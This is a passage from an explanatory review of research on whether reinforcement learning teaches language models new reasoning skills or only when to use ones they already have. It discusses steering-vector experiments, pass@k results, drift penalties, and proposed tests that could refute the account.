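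The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal signals determined which vector to add. With four models trained by RL from Open-Reasoner-Zero, adding the vectors closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on mathematics tests. Only about 5 to 12% of the tokens were steered. With four of DeepSeek's distilled models, the method closed 11% of the gap on average and none of it for the two smallest. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

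The difference between RL and distillation is more persuasive than the 76%. The researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may carry some of what that model learned. Part of the gap may also come from answer format, which steering a few tokens could fix. But the method had the same advantages with the distilled models and still recovered little of the gap. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result does not show that a model uses its skills at the right moment in other subjects.

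### Testing the account

The idea that training teaches a model to choose among strategies it already has explains several puzzling results. Chains of thought from Countdown can help with science questions because trying and checking helps with both. Goudarzi and colleagues found that training on problems solved by the same method helped more than training on problems about the same topic. Training on pencil puzzles can make a model give up backtracking once its first approach usually works, which hurts it on harder problems. The idea also explains the weak gains in medicine and law, where a model often lacks a fact that no change of strategy can supply.

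It explains other results less well. Many gains come from stating an answer where the grading program can find it, which is a strategy only in a very loose sense. The theorem also implies that a small drift penalty should preserve variety, because without one the model keeps only the working strategies that were most likely at the start. Yue and colleagues found the opposite. With a penalty of 0.001, their model had a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than without one.

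The account's main weakness is that it explains results only after the fact, because nobody has measured the similarities that determine the favoured set in a real language model. Whether a task improves or gets worse, one can say afterwards that training favoured a strategy that would produce that result.

A fairer test would record predictions before training. Researchers could label several hundred of the base model's responses to each question in a new subject and note how often each strategy appears and succeeds. If two strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the base model uses them in a ratio of five to three, that ratio should stay the same after RL. A large and repeatable change would contradict the theorem, although the looser idea that RL amplifies existing strategies could still be true.

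That looser idea can be refuted only if a limit is set in advance. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so without a limit one can always claim that a solution was already "in" the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) is more careful and treats pass@k as an imperfect measure of whether a model can produce a full solution. Zhang and colleagues' results on longer problems show that a model may have every step it needs and still never combine them in a test.

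A decisive experiment would start with a model whose pretraining data is public and a task on which it fails all 10,000 attempts at each problem. Its chance of solving any given problem would then be below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The researchers would then apply RL, without a teacher, to other tasks whose solutions do not use the strategy this task requires. If the trained model then solved half of the original problems, with every step checked, RL could not have achieved this just by making existing strategies more frequent. Gemma's jump from 0 to 749 correct plans on a BoxNet problem does not meet this standard. After 1,024 failures, its original chance of success could still have been as high as 0.29%, and nobody knows whether training on the mathematics problems had rewarded the same kind of planning.
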